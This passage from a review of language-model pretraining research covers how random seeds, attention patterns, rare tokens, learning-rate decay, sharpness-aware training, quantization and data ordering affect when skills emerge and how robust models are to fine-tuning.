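Guessing would give a score of 25%. The lower group had not learned to answer with one of the four letters, so the two groups differ mainly in whether they had learned the exam's format. With 10% exam questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format with every seed. A shorter run would also give a model fewer examples of a rare skill, but Zhao and colleagues varied the proportion of examples and did not test shorter runs.

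In a third experiment, they trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit both the English rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a rule that depends only on word order. Most six-layer models learned the English rule and scored 100% on sentences where the rules give different answers, but some learned the word-order rule and scored 0%. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently.

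These splits can make progress look smooth when it isn't. The average over many seeds is:

average = p × (score of successful runs) + (1 − p) × (score of failed runs)

Here p is the share of runs that succeed. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%. If p rises from 0.3 to 0.6 as models get larger, the average climbs from 30.5% to 56%, although no model scores near 56%. Someone who trains one model of each size may see a sudden jump, and someone else with different seeds may see it at another size. Zhao and colleagues found separate groups even when they measured the loss, which varies continuously, so the jump is not always an artefact of marking answers right or wrong.

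### Attention patterns and sudden skills

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the PolyPythias models. In one task, the prompt gave a number sequence ending in 9, then repeated it without the 9. They counted the skill as having emerged when the model's most likely next token was 9. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned this, but some smaller ones never did. The models that learned it did so at different points in training, and larger models were faster on average. Within a single run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the run.

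The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, which set how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. To do the repetition task, the model needed some heads that focus on the previous token and others that copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Just before the jump, these heads still spread their attention almost evenly.

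To test whether attention was holding the model back, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint without the skill and replaced only the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the increase in the probability of the right answer, so the rest of the model already had most of what the skill required. Replacing the patterns in more heads recovered more of the increase, which suggests that the skill depends on several heads working together.

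The researchers then trained small models on artificial data for which they knew the right attention pattern. The model received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones, each depending on three of the originals. The loss stayed flat for long periods and fell in sudden steps as the model learned which three input bits determined another part of the output. When the researchers built the right pattern into the attention heads, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. With 32 bits and a moderate number of relevant ones, the models could not learn the task. If this carries over to real text, a model is more likely to be late in learning skills that require finding a few relevant words in a long passage.

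### How far the results on seeds conflict

Van der Wal and colleagues describe training as largely stable, while Baherwani and colleagues, using the same models, describe skills as appearing at random. Both can be right because the first paper measured averages over many questions and the second measured single skills. If each run had an independent 50% chance of acquiring each of 100 skills, most runs would acquire between 45 and 55 of them and have similar average scores, but any two runs would share only about 25 skills.

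Real runs agree more than that, but far from completely. Van der Wal and colleagues compared individual answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On a test with four options, all chosen equally often, two models with that kappa would give the same answer about 62% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found only one group when they measured loss on general text, but separate groups when they measured loss on the exam questions.

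Random arrival times are harder to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' finding that different models learn skills in a similar order. The order probably holds because the gaps between when skills arrive are often larger than the effect of chance. Copying, for example, can arrive somewhat early or late and still come well before multi-step arithmetic. Most of Liu and colleagues' models were also larger than any in PolyPythias, and Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquire skills more reliably. But Liu and colleagues tested only one run of each model, so they could not measure how much the order changes with the seed.

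A developer who trains only one full-size model has the same problem. If a skill is missing at the end, nobody can tell from that run alone whether more training would have produced it or whether another seed would have been enough.

### Rare words

Fehlauer and colleagues measured how much models with different seeds disagree about the next token, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) × log(p(s)/q(s))

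Here p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two models give to the token s, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the models make identical predictions. The comparison covered five seeds at each PolyPythias size on 4,662 tokens of text.

At first the models made very similar predictions because they all gave every token nearly the same probability. Their predictions became more similar until step 256, as the models learned how common each word was. Over roughly the next 2,000 steps, the predictions diverged as the models learned to use context. They then slowly became more similar again, faster in larger models. The smallest models ended training with predictions about as far apart as when they began.

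Models trained from different seeds came to make similar predictions for frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of". Their predictions for rare words differed more at the end of training than at the start. Their loss on rare words still fell, so they were improving in different ways. At this size, a model's predictions for rare words depend a good deal on its seed. One of the five runs with 410 million parameters, seed 3, was an outlier in van der Wal and colleagues' analysis, and including it may have exaggerated the disagreement at that size.

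### Tokens the model has hardly seen

Some tokens are so rare in the training text that the model learns almost nothing about them. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and several later models. Prompts containing such a token can produce garbled or invented output.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains how this happens. Before training a model, a developer builds a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The developer usually starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text. If that sample differs from the model's training text, the vocabulary will contain tokens that the model seldom or never encounters. Several long tokens in the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, came from one document full of repeated dummy text.

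Land and Bartolo call these tokens under-trained. The word means something different here than it does for a whole model, because more training won't always help. A token that occurs once in every 10 billion tokens will appear about 30 times in a run of 300 billion tokens and 1,500 times in a run of 15 trillion, but a token absent from the training text stays untrained however long the run lasts.

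The weights show which tokens these are. In most models, each token has separate input and output embeddings. Training changes an input embedding only when its token appears, apart from weight decay, which routinely shrinks the weights. The input embeddings of unseen tokens therefore shrink towards zero or stay at their small starting values, so a search for unusually short embeddings finds them. When a model uses the same embeddings for input and output, Land and Bartolo instead average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused and look for others that point in a similar direction.

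They then checked the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with prompts that would make a model repeat a normal token. They counted a candidate as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. They also tested the entire vocabulary of one OLMo model and found that the shorter check had caught about nine in ten of the tokens that failed. Every model they examined had some of these tokens, typically 0.1 to 1% of its vocabulary. The number depended heavily on where the tokenizer came from.

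| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own, built from the text used to train the model | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 of 993 |

A new tokenizer removes old problem tokens but may add others. Suspected problem tokens from Claude 2's tokenizer had no effect on the Claude 3 models. GPT-4o also had a new tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo found problem tokens in it, including some apparently taken from Chinese advertisements. They tested models only up to 2024, so their results don't show whether current models still have such tokens. The mismatch that causes them can recur whenever a developer builds a new tokenizer or reuses an old one. Land and Bartolo recommend checking for them after a small test run, when the developer can still change the tokenizer.

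### A mid-run checkpoint is not a short run

Nearly all of this timing evidence comes from checkpoints saved while the learning rate was still well above its final value. Pythia's checkpoint at 150 billion tokens, for example, is halfway through a cosine schedule planned for 300 billion. A completed run of 150 billion tokens might produce some skills that this checkpoint lacks, in which case the checkpoints overstate how much training those skills need.

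Researchers could find out by testing decayed branches like those of LLM-jp-4, but the two studies of skill order trained none. The order in which skills appear is probably more reliable than the dates, because a delay that affected all skills equally would leave the order unchanged. But nobody has shown that the delay is equal. As the previous section noted, some benchmark scores jump when decay begins and others do not.

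Model size also limits this evidence. Liu and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the largest in the public set of repeated runs has 410 million. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one larger set, ten versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on 210 billion tokens each, but its checkpoints are not public. Larger models learned the simple skills sooner and with more of the seeds, so a frontier model would probably still learn to copy a string or form a plural in a shortened run. The skills people want from such a model, such as long chains of reasoning or using software tools, are much harder than anything in these tests and also depend on post-training.

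## Experiments on pretraining length and learning-rate decay

A model whose pretraining stops early may miss some skills that appear late in training, but pretraining for too long can also do harm. In March 2025, Springer and colleagues reported that extra pretraining improved a small model but left it worse after fine-tuning. Almost every model people use has been fine-tuned, so if this result holds generally, a shorter pretraining run could sometimes produce a better product. Later papers also report that fine-tuning damages some pretrained models more than others, but several attribute this more to learning-rate decay than to the number of tokens.

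### OLMo-1B after 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens

Springer and colleagues took six checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B, saved after 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens of pretraining. They fine-tuned each one on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of 180,000 instructions and responses. For each checkpoint, they tried seven fine-tuning learning rates and kept the one with the best score on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model judges how often a model's answers beat those of a reference model. They used a fine-tuned OLMo-1B as the reference because GPT-4, the usual choice, would have won nearly every time.

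The checkpoints improved steadily with more tokens before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token model scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token model on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. It performed at roughly the level of the fine-tuned 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, so the second half of pretraining had not improved the fine-tuned model.

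The damage depended on what the researchers were teaching the model. When they trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on image tasks kept rising with pretraining length, but scores on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell.

Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-1B's decline began at about 2,500. The larger models may not be subject to the decline, or they may not have trained long enough for it to appear.

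### Progressive sensitivity

The OLMo-1B checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in number of training tokens. To avoid this, Springer and colleagues trained their own models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters. They used six budgets from 4 to 128 billion tokens, and each run had its own cosine schedule that reduced the learning rate to zero. They concentrated on the 30-million-parameter model, for which the budgets range from about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter.

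They first damaged the finished models at random:

θ′ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

Here θ is the model's weights, ε is random noise and γ sets the size of the noise. Σ scales the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's initial weights, so models trained on different numbers of tokens receive equally large noise. The researchers compared each model's perplexity on web text before and after adding the noise. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better.

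The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained on more tokens, which Springer and colleagues call progressive sensitivity. Longer pretraining still helps at first, because the model's perplexity before the noise is also improving. In an invented example, perplexity before the noise is 30 after a short run, 26 after a medium one and 25 after a long one, and the noise adds 1, 2 and 4. Perplexity after the noise is then 31, 28 and 29, so the medium run does best and a graph of perplexity against training length is U-shaped. Larger disturbances move the bottom of the U towards shorter runs.

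Fine-tuning produced the same pattern. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, the weights moved about equally far regardless of pretraining length, but models pretrained for longer lost more of their ability to predict web text.

When the researchers chose the fine-tuning learning rate to suit each model, as a developer would in practice, long pretraining still eventually worsened perplexity on web text after fine-tuning on mathematics, Python code and two classification tasks. On two classification tasks, it also worsened performance on the task the model was learning. Other tasks showed no harm. If the best fine-tuning rate falls quickly enough as pretraining gets longer, the lower rate offsets the model's extra sensitivity. If it doesn't, the developer can still choose a lower rate to protect the old skills, but the model will learn the new task less well.

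Springer and colleagues also proved that progressive sensitivity leads to a turning point in a much simpler system, a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the error by σ², but it also gives the noise something new to disturb. If the network has width d, learning the feature changes the error after noise by at least:

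(2dγ² − σ) × σ

When 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 0.3 lowers the error by 0.09 but adds at least 0.15 to the damage from noise, so the damaged network's error rises. Features learned later are weaker, and each one raises that error further. The proof supplies a mechanism, but it can't be used to predict where the turning point lies in a language model.

### Learning-rate decay as a cause

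Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, offer a different account, based on sharpness. Sharpness measures how steeply the loss curves upwards as the weights move away from their trained values. A model in a narrow ravine of the loss has higher sharpness than one in a wide, shallow valley. Rofin and colleagues define sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), which is the curvature in the steepest direction.

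A high learning rate keeps a model out of narrow ravines in the loss landscape. In Topollai and Choromanska's analysis, each step multiplies the error by (1 − ηh)², where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. When ηh is 2.1, this factor is 1.21, so the error grows with every step and the model leaves the ravine. Training can settle only where the curvature is below 2/η. In experiments with plain gradient descent, the maximum curvature rises to about this limit and hovers there. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises the limit tenfold, so decay lets the model enter ravines that were too narrow before. Rofin and colleagues caution that nobody has proved that language models follow this rule, since developers train them on random batches with optimizers that adapt the step size to the curvature.

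They looked for the effect in five models with public checkpoints. Calculating true sharpness is impractical for models with billions of parameters, so they added tiny random noise to the weights and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. In a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, this estimate closely followed the true value. Two of the five models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Apertus with 8 billion, had warmup-stable-decay schedules. In both, estimated sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall.

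The researchers then fine-tuned successive checkpoints for 500 steps each and measured the drop in average accuracy on six general benchmarks. At high fine-tuning learning rates, the drop for SmolLM3 suddenly grew once its pretraining learning rate began to decay. Its internal representations also began to shift more during fine-tuning at that point. If training on more tokens were enough to make models fragile, the damage should have grown throughout the long phase when the learning rate was constant.

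Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that timing doesn't prove that decay caused the rise in sharpness. Their estimate of sharpness is also a noise test much like the one Springer and colleagues used, so it shows when sensitivity rose but doesn't independently explain why. To test the effect of decay directly, they trained a late SmolLM3 checkpoint for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, and in a parallel run they decayed the rate to zero over the last 1,000 steps. Sharpness should have risen in the run with decay, but it was similar in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. The researchers suspect that the run was too short or that switching to a different training dataset disturbed it. The test had already taken more than 50 hours on four GPUs, and they did not extend it.

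They also fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at several constant learning rates and compared them at the same loss on the fine-tuning data. Models trained at higher rates had forgotten more. This is evidence against the idea that a small model simply lacks the capacity to fit the new data without discarding old knowledge, because in that case models that reached the same loss should have forgotten about the same amount. The practical advice is to use the lowest fine-tuning rate at which the model still learns the task.

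### Pretraining with no decay at all

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) provides another form of the causal test that Rofin and colleagues could not complete. The researchers pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on several learning-rate schedules. Some schedules decayed the rate to zero or to 10% of its peak along a cosine, a straight line or a short final drop, and one kept it at its peak until the last step. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same supervised data, searching a wide range of learning rates for the best one.

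The table compares the constant schedule with the best decaying schedule on each measure. The scores are averages over benchmarks, in points.

| Setting | Difference in loss before SFT | Difference in score before SFT | Difference in score after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, pretraining only | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B, pretraining only | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, with midtraining | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
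| 8B, with midtraining | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, then 500 billion of midtraining | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In all six settings, the model without decay was worse before SFT and better after it. Within each setting the models differed only in their schedules, so either the schedule or chance caused the reversal. Chance could explain any single row. In the first row, for example, the decaying schedules differed from one another by up to 0.9 points after SFT, three times the constant schedule's advantage. Chance is less likely to explain six results in the same direction, though the six are not fully independent.

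Yano and colleagues also estimated sharpness as the sum of the curvatures in all directions instead of the largest one. The 1-billion-parameter models with decay were two to three times as sharp as the one without. Across schedules, sharper models tended to score lower after SFT, with a correlation of −0.71, although there were only a few schedules to compare.

If a warmup-stable-decay run stops before its decay phase begins, it ends in the same state as one of these constant runs. By the usual measures of a base model, it looks unfinished, and Tissue and colleagues' formula estimates how much worse it is without the decay. For a model that will go through SFT, skipping the decay may do no harm or may even help. The benchmarks here covered instruction following, knowledge, truthfulness and, in the runs with midtraining, reasoning. They didn't measure whether the constant schedule also makes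 a model more consistent from one attempt to the next.

### Runs that all decayed to zero

Learning-rate decay alone can't explain the effect in any simple way. In Springer and colleagues' controlled experiments, every run finished with a learning rate of zero, yet models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. If the final learning rate alone determined sensitivity, the models trained on 4 billion and 128 billion tokens should have been equally sensitive. Rofin and colleagues claim only that decay drives the effect "rather than token budget alone".

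The two findings may fit together, because a longer cosine schedule has a longer decay. After a 10% warmup, a cosine that ends at zero spends about the last 18% of the run below a tenth of the peak learning rate. That is 0.7 billion tokens in a 4-billion-token run and 24 billion in a 128-billion-token run. If a model needs time at low learning rates to move into a narrow ravine, the longer run provides 32 times as much. Token count may therefore matter in these experiments partly because longer runs spend more time at low learning rates. Springer and colleagues didn't vary token count and time at low learning rates separately.

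In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a May 2026 paper that shares three authors with the original study, the team trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens and varied only the length of the final decay. Decaying over the last 20% of steps gave the best base model. But after fine-tuning on code, models decayed over the last 5%, the shortest period tried, forgot the least while learning the new data equally well. A higher peak learning rate also helped, even where it made the base model worse. The schedule therefore has an effect even at a fixed token budget, but the experiment doesn't show whether more tokens would make a model more fragile if the decay always lasted the same number of steps.

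### Training for flatness

The main purpose of that paper was to find a remedy. For small changes to the weights, the rise in pretraining loss is approximately:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in the direction of the move

Halving the distance the weights move during fine-tuning cuts forgetting to a quarter, but the model may also learn less. Halving the curvature cuts forgetting in half without limiting that movement. However, a developer can't measure curvature in the relevant direction during pretraining without knowing what the later fine-tuning will be.

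The team therefore reduced curvature generally, using an existing method called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). An ordinary training step calculates which direction lowers the loss and moves the weights that way. A SAM step first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss. It calculates the downhill direction there, then returns to the original weights and applies that change to them. In effect, training minimises the highest loss near the current weights, so it favours weights whose neighbours also have low loss. Each step needs two calculations instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation.

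The comparison included over 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs, with models of 20 to 150 million parameters and up to 192 billion tokens. In the 60-million-parameter model with the largest budget, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after ordinary training and by 0.1 after SAM, when both versions had reached the same loss on the code. SAM's benefit was smallest for instruction data, probably because that data most resembled the pretraining text.

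SAM's advantage grew with the token budget. SAM models also forgot less than ordinary models with the same pretraining loss, which is evidence against the explanation that SAM learns more slowly and so works like a shorter run. Ordinary models often began to forget more once their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, but the SAM models showed no such turning point within the budgets tested.

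Because the length of decay had mattered so much, the team also tried using SAM only during the decay phase. With a decay over the last 10% of steps, this added about 10% to training compute, instead of the 100% added by using SAM throughout, and kept much of the benefit. They then ran the 50-billion-token midtraining phase of OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, once with the standard optimizer and once with SAM. Before fine-tuning, the standard model averaged 43.2 on a set of benchmarks and the SAM model averaged 42.9. The table shows how much SAM reduced the drop in benchmark scores after fine-tuning.

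| Later change to OLMo-2-1B | Reduction in loss of performance with SAM |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Storing the weights in 4 bits | 40% |

The paper is inconsistent about another dataset, MusicPile, which contains text about music. Its results section reports that SAM reduced forgetting on all four fine-tuning datasets, but its conclusion says SAM did not help on MusicPile. If the conclusion is right, a flatter model does not forget less under every kind of fine-tuning, perhaps because SAM lowered the curvature in some directions but not in those that mattered for music.

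Springer and colleagues found that for large changes, the actual loss was well above what the curvature formula predicts, and concluded that sharpness alone doesn't explain the sensitivity. The SAM team instead found that the formula's prediction was usually too high. The experiments used different model sizes and fine-tuning data, which may account for the disagreement. In both, the formula worked only for small changes, so measuring curvature can help a developer choose between training recipes but not predict how much a particular fine-tuning run will raise the loss.

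### Rounding the weights

Quantization is a second test of fragility. Developers usually train with 16 bits per weight and then store the finished weights with fewer, which makes the model smaller and often faster to run. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so quantization software divides the weights into groups, typically of 128, and gives each group its own scale. Rounding still changes nearly every weight slightly. Because rounding teaches the model nothing new, researchers don't have to weigh any loss of performance against something learned.

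*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) concluded that longer training makes this damage worse. Its main evidence came from 20 checkpoints at each of six Pythia sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, saved during the first 206 billion tokens. After rounding them to 2, 3 and 4 bits, the researchers fitted a law for the increase in loss:

increase = 0.017 × D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967)

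D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters outside the embeddings, and P the number of bits. Doubling the tokens multiplies the damage by 1.44, doubling the parameters reduces it by about 15%, and going from 4 bits to 3 makes it nearly five times as large. Equations of the same form also fitted other model families, including Llama and Qwen.

That paper uses "undertrained" in an unusual sense, to describe a model whose performance barely drops when its weights are rounded, on the theory that it hasn't yet made use of their fine detail. By this standard, a 405-billion-parameter model would need nearly 50 trillion training tokens before 4-bit rounding raised its loss by 0.2, an increase that would cut the probability of the correct token by about a fifth. The researchers also projected that 2-bit and 3-bit rounding would severely damage models trained on 100 trillion tokens,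 almost 500 times as many as any model in their Pythia data.

One proposed explanation for the trend is the size of recent weight changes. Early in training, the weights change a lot between checkpoints, so the model has to tolerate disturbance. Late in training, they barely change, and rounding pushes them outside their recent range. But Pythia's weights also change less because its cosine schedule lowers the learning rate during training.

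Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping separated the effects of training length and learning-rate decay in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (October 2025). They rounded the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion parameters and runs of up to 15 trillion tokens. SmolLM3 gave the clearest result. The damage from 4-bit rounding rose early in training, then stayed roughly level through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. When decay began, the damage rose far above any earlier level. By the end of the constant phase, SmolLM3 had processed more than 3,000 tokens per parameter, above the ratio at which fine-tuning began to harm OLMo-1B.

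The OLMo 2 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. Damage grew gradually during a long cosine schedule and sharply during the steep linear decay that followed. That last phase also introduced new, higher-quality training data, so in these models the effect of decay can't be separated from that of the new data.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained their own models with 160 million parameters. They started one run at a constant learning rate, branched off decays at several points between 12 and 82 billion tokens, and continued the original run to 100 billion. Rounding damaged every branch by a similar amount once its decay was complete, despite the eightfold range in tokens. With cosine schedules, the damage varied with run length, but changing the peak learning rate made a larger difference. They conclude that the effect attributed to the data in earlier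 work, including the 2024 law, was due to the schedule.

That conclusion is a little too strong for the smallest models. In one of their comparisons, rounding did more damage to a 70-million-parameter model as its token budget grew, even with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, though the damage grew more slowly than with a cosine schedule. The SAM team's 60-million-parameter models were also most sensitive to 4-bit rounding at the highest token budgets, even when the decay took up only the last 10% of the run. Those budgets reached 3,200 tokens per parameter, about five times the highest ratio in the 160-million-parameter experiment.

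An interaction between training length and learning-rate decay would explain most of these results. A very long phase at a constant learning rate does little harm by itself, as SmolLM3 shows, but it may leave a small model in a state where the decay does more damage. This would also explain why the controlled runs of Springer and colleagues differed even though they all ended at a learning rate of zero. Testing this would require runs of very different lengths that extend well past 1,000 tokens per parameter and decay over the same number of steps.

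Developers who want the lower loss from decay may be able to recover some of the robustness by averaging weights. The OLMo 2 team made its final 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter models by averaging several versions trained on different data in the last phase. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that rounding damaged each averaged model less than any of the versions that went into it. The released SmolLM3, a weighted average of two checkpoints, was likewise more robust than either. Among SmolLM3's other post-training stages, extending the length of text it could handle reduced the damage from rounding, midtraining on reasoning greatly increased it, and SFT and preference tuning reduced it again.

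### From small models to frontier models

In models with up to about 1 billion parameters, it is well established that a better base model can end up worse than a weaker one after fine-tuning or rounding, and that the learning-rate schedule affects how much performance is lost. Some of the evidence on the schedule comes from experiments that changed only the schedule. The separate effect of token count is less certain, and its size matters when deciding how long to train.

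The results for 7-billion-parameter models can't settle that point because the runs were probably too short. In OLMo-1B, harm began to appear after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A model seven times as large would reach its threshold at 17.5 trillion tokens if the threshold grows in proportion to the number of parameters, or at about 5.8 trillion if it grows as slowly as the 2024 quantization law implies. Both figures are rough extrapolations from one model, but both are well above the 3 trillion tokens at which Springer and colleagues report no harm.

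Some developers of small models have exceeded both figures, as the K2 team did with its 7-billion-parameter model. That team decayed the learning rate only in midtraining. In Yano and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way scored lower after SFT than models trained with no decay at any stage, by 0.8 points at 1 billion parameters and 2.5 points at 8 billion.

Even by the higher count, K2-Horizon's flagship trained on 640 tokens per parameter, far below the 2,500 at which OLMo-1B's decline began. If this ratio determines when decline begins, overlong pretraining is mainly a danger for heavily trained small models. Sharpening during learning-rate decay doesn't obviously depend on the ratio and could affect a model of any size. The best evidence here that it occurs in larger models comes from the rounding experiments, which reached 32 billion parameters, while the fine-tuning comparisons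 stop at 8 billion.

Frontier post-training also involves much more than the SFT in these experiments. Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning (RL) to future work, and the SAM team lists it and preference tuning among the open questions. RL has its own form of overtraining. A sharp base model might lose more or less during RL than during SFT, and the fine-tuning results don't show which.

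## Experiments on the order of training data and the timing of safety data

Developers schedule both the learning rate and the order of the training text, and they often change the two together. In OLMo 2, for instance, higher-quality data arrived just as the learning rate began its steep final decay. The order of the text also determines what a shortened run leaves out. A run that stops at 90% misses about a tenth of every kind of text if the order is random, but it may miss all of one kind if the developer saved that kind for the end. If Olmo 3 had stopped with 4% of its tokens left, it would have missed both its midtraining and its long-document phase.

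### Sorting the training text

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models on the same text in different orders to isolate the effect of order. They cut the Pythia models' training set into samples of 2,048 tokens and trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens. One order was random. Each of the other three sorted the samples from low to high by one measure: the average age at which people learn the sample's words, the average frequency of those words in English, or the variety of its verbs (the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number).

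They tested the finished models on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which the model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 50%. Only a few kinds of grammar showed a consistent difference between the orders. The table gives percent accuracy for two of them: clauses such as "what she bought", where the object has moved to the front, and phrases such as "at least" and "at most". The last column is a simple average.

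| Grammar tested | Order | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What she bought" | Verb variety | 54.6 | 74.2 | 77.5 | 76.2 | 82.2 | 72.9 |
| "What she bought" | Random | 42.4 | 55.5 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 83.7 | 64.1 |
| "At least", "at most" | Word frequency | 35.5 | 62.6 | 43.8 | 80.5 | 89.1 | 62.3 |
| "At least", "at most" | Verb variety | 31.4 | 47.4 | 71.5 | 77.6 | 86.6 | 62.9 |
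| "At least", "at most" | Random | 61.9 | 63.1 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 85.6 | 76.3 |

Sorting by verb variety gained about 9 points on one skill and lost about 13 on the other. Sorting by word frequency lost about 14 points on the phrases. All three average changes come from the smaller models, and each had vanished or reversed at 410 million parameters. Elgaar and Amiri don't claim that any order improved accuracy in general.

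Some of these differences may be due to chance. Scores on individual skills vary a good deal with the random seed, and most cells in the table come from a single run. With random order, the score on "at least" and "at most" was 10 points lower at 410 million parameters than at 160 million, which is hard to explain except as variation between runs.

Sorting by frequency also changed the order of the sources, putting much of the GitHub code early and most of the general web pages late. Elgaar and Amiri suggest that this deprived the models of natural sentences when they would have learned how quantifiers work, but they can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of source. If training in this order stopped halfway, the model would have had plenty of code and rather little ordinary prose.

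The orders gave similar results after 10 to 60 billion tokens and diverged only in very long runs. With random order, the smaller models' loss fell and then rose before 300 billion tokens, while a few directions came to dominate the output layer's weights. The sorted runs mostly avoided this. But a 14-million-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens sees over 21,000 tokens per parameter, and the effect had nearly disappeared at 410 million parameters. Differences were also smaller in 1-billion-parameter runs that compared only the random and verb-variety orders. For large models, sorting all the data this way probably matters much less than which data the developer saves for the end of training.

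### Good data at a low learning rate

Developers commonly save their best data for the last part of pretraining, when the learning rate is also falling. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) blamed this combination for the disappointing results of earlier attempts to train on data in ascending order of quality.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026) reports over 250 training runs. The main model had 630 million parameters and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. The team trained it on 21 billion more tokens, of which 10%, 25% or 48% came from a mathematics dataset. For each share, they varied when the mathematics data appeared in training and when the learning rate fell.

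When the learning rate fell throughout the 21 billion tokens, the loss on mathematics was lowest if the mathematics came early and was mixed with web text. With a constant learning rate, it was lowest if all the mathematics came at the end, without web text. This reversal occurred at every share of mathematics tested, and also in a 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

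The team explains the reversal with a simplified model of training, in which progress on mathematics depends on this sum over all steps:

R = Σ η(t) × γ(t)

Here η(t) is the learning rate at step t, and γ(t) is the share of mathematics in that step's batch. A skill that only the mathematics data can teach starts with some loss, and training multiplies it by e^(−2λR), where λ is the curvature of the loss for that skill. Suppose that a tenth of the data is mathematics and that λR would be 10 if every step used only mathematics at the peak rate. The fraction of the starting loss that remains is then:

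| Learning rate | All mathematics in the last tenth | Mathematics spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 14% | 14% |
| Falling in a straight line to zero | 90% | 37% |

With the falling schedule, the learning rate averages 5% of its peak over the last tenth of the run. The model still processes every mathematics token, but each one changes the weights very little.

The formula so far leaves out noise. Batches of web text also randomly shift the weights used for mathematics, and only later mathematics data can correct this. At a constant learning rate, R is the same wherever the mathematics data is placed, so it is best placed at the end, where it can correct the noise from the earlier web text. With a falling rate, placing the mathematics earlier makes R larger but leaves more of the noise uncorrected, so the developer has to balance the two. Under some further assumptions, the team proved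 that the best order in this case begins with web text, moves to a mixture with a rising share of mathematics, and ends with mathematics alone. The proof applies to a quadratic loss, which is far simpler than a language model's, but its predictions agree with the team's experiments.

If the developer can change both schedules, it is better to introduce the good data while the learning rate is high and lower the rate only later. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the length of the decay, the best decay took up between 10% and 40% of the period after the mathematics first appeared. A constant rate and a decay that began with the mathematics both did worse.

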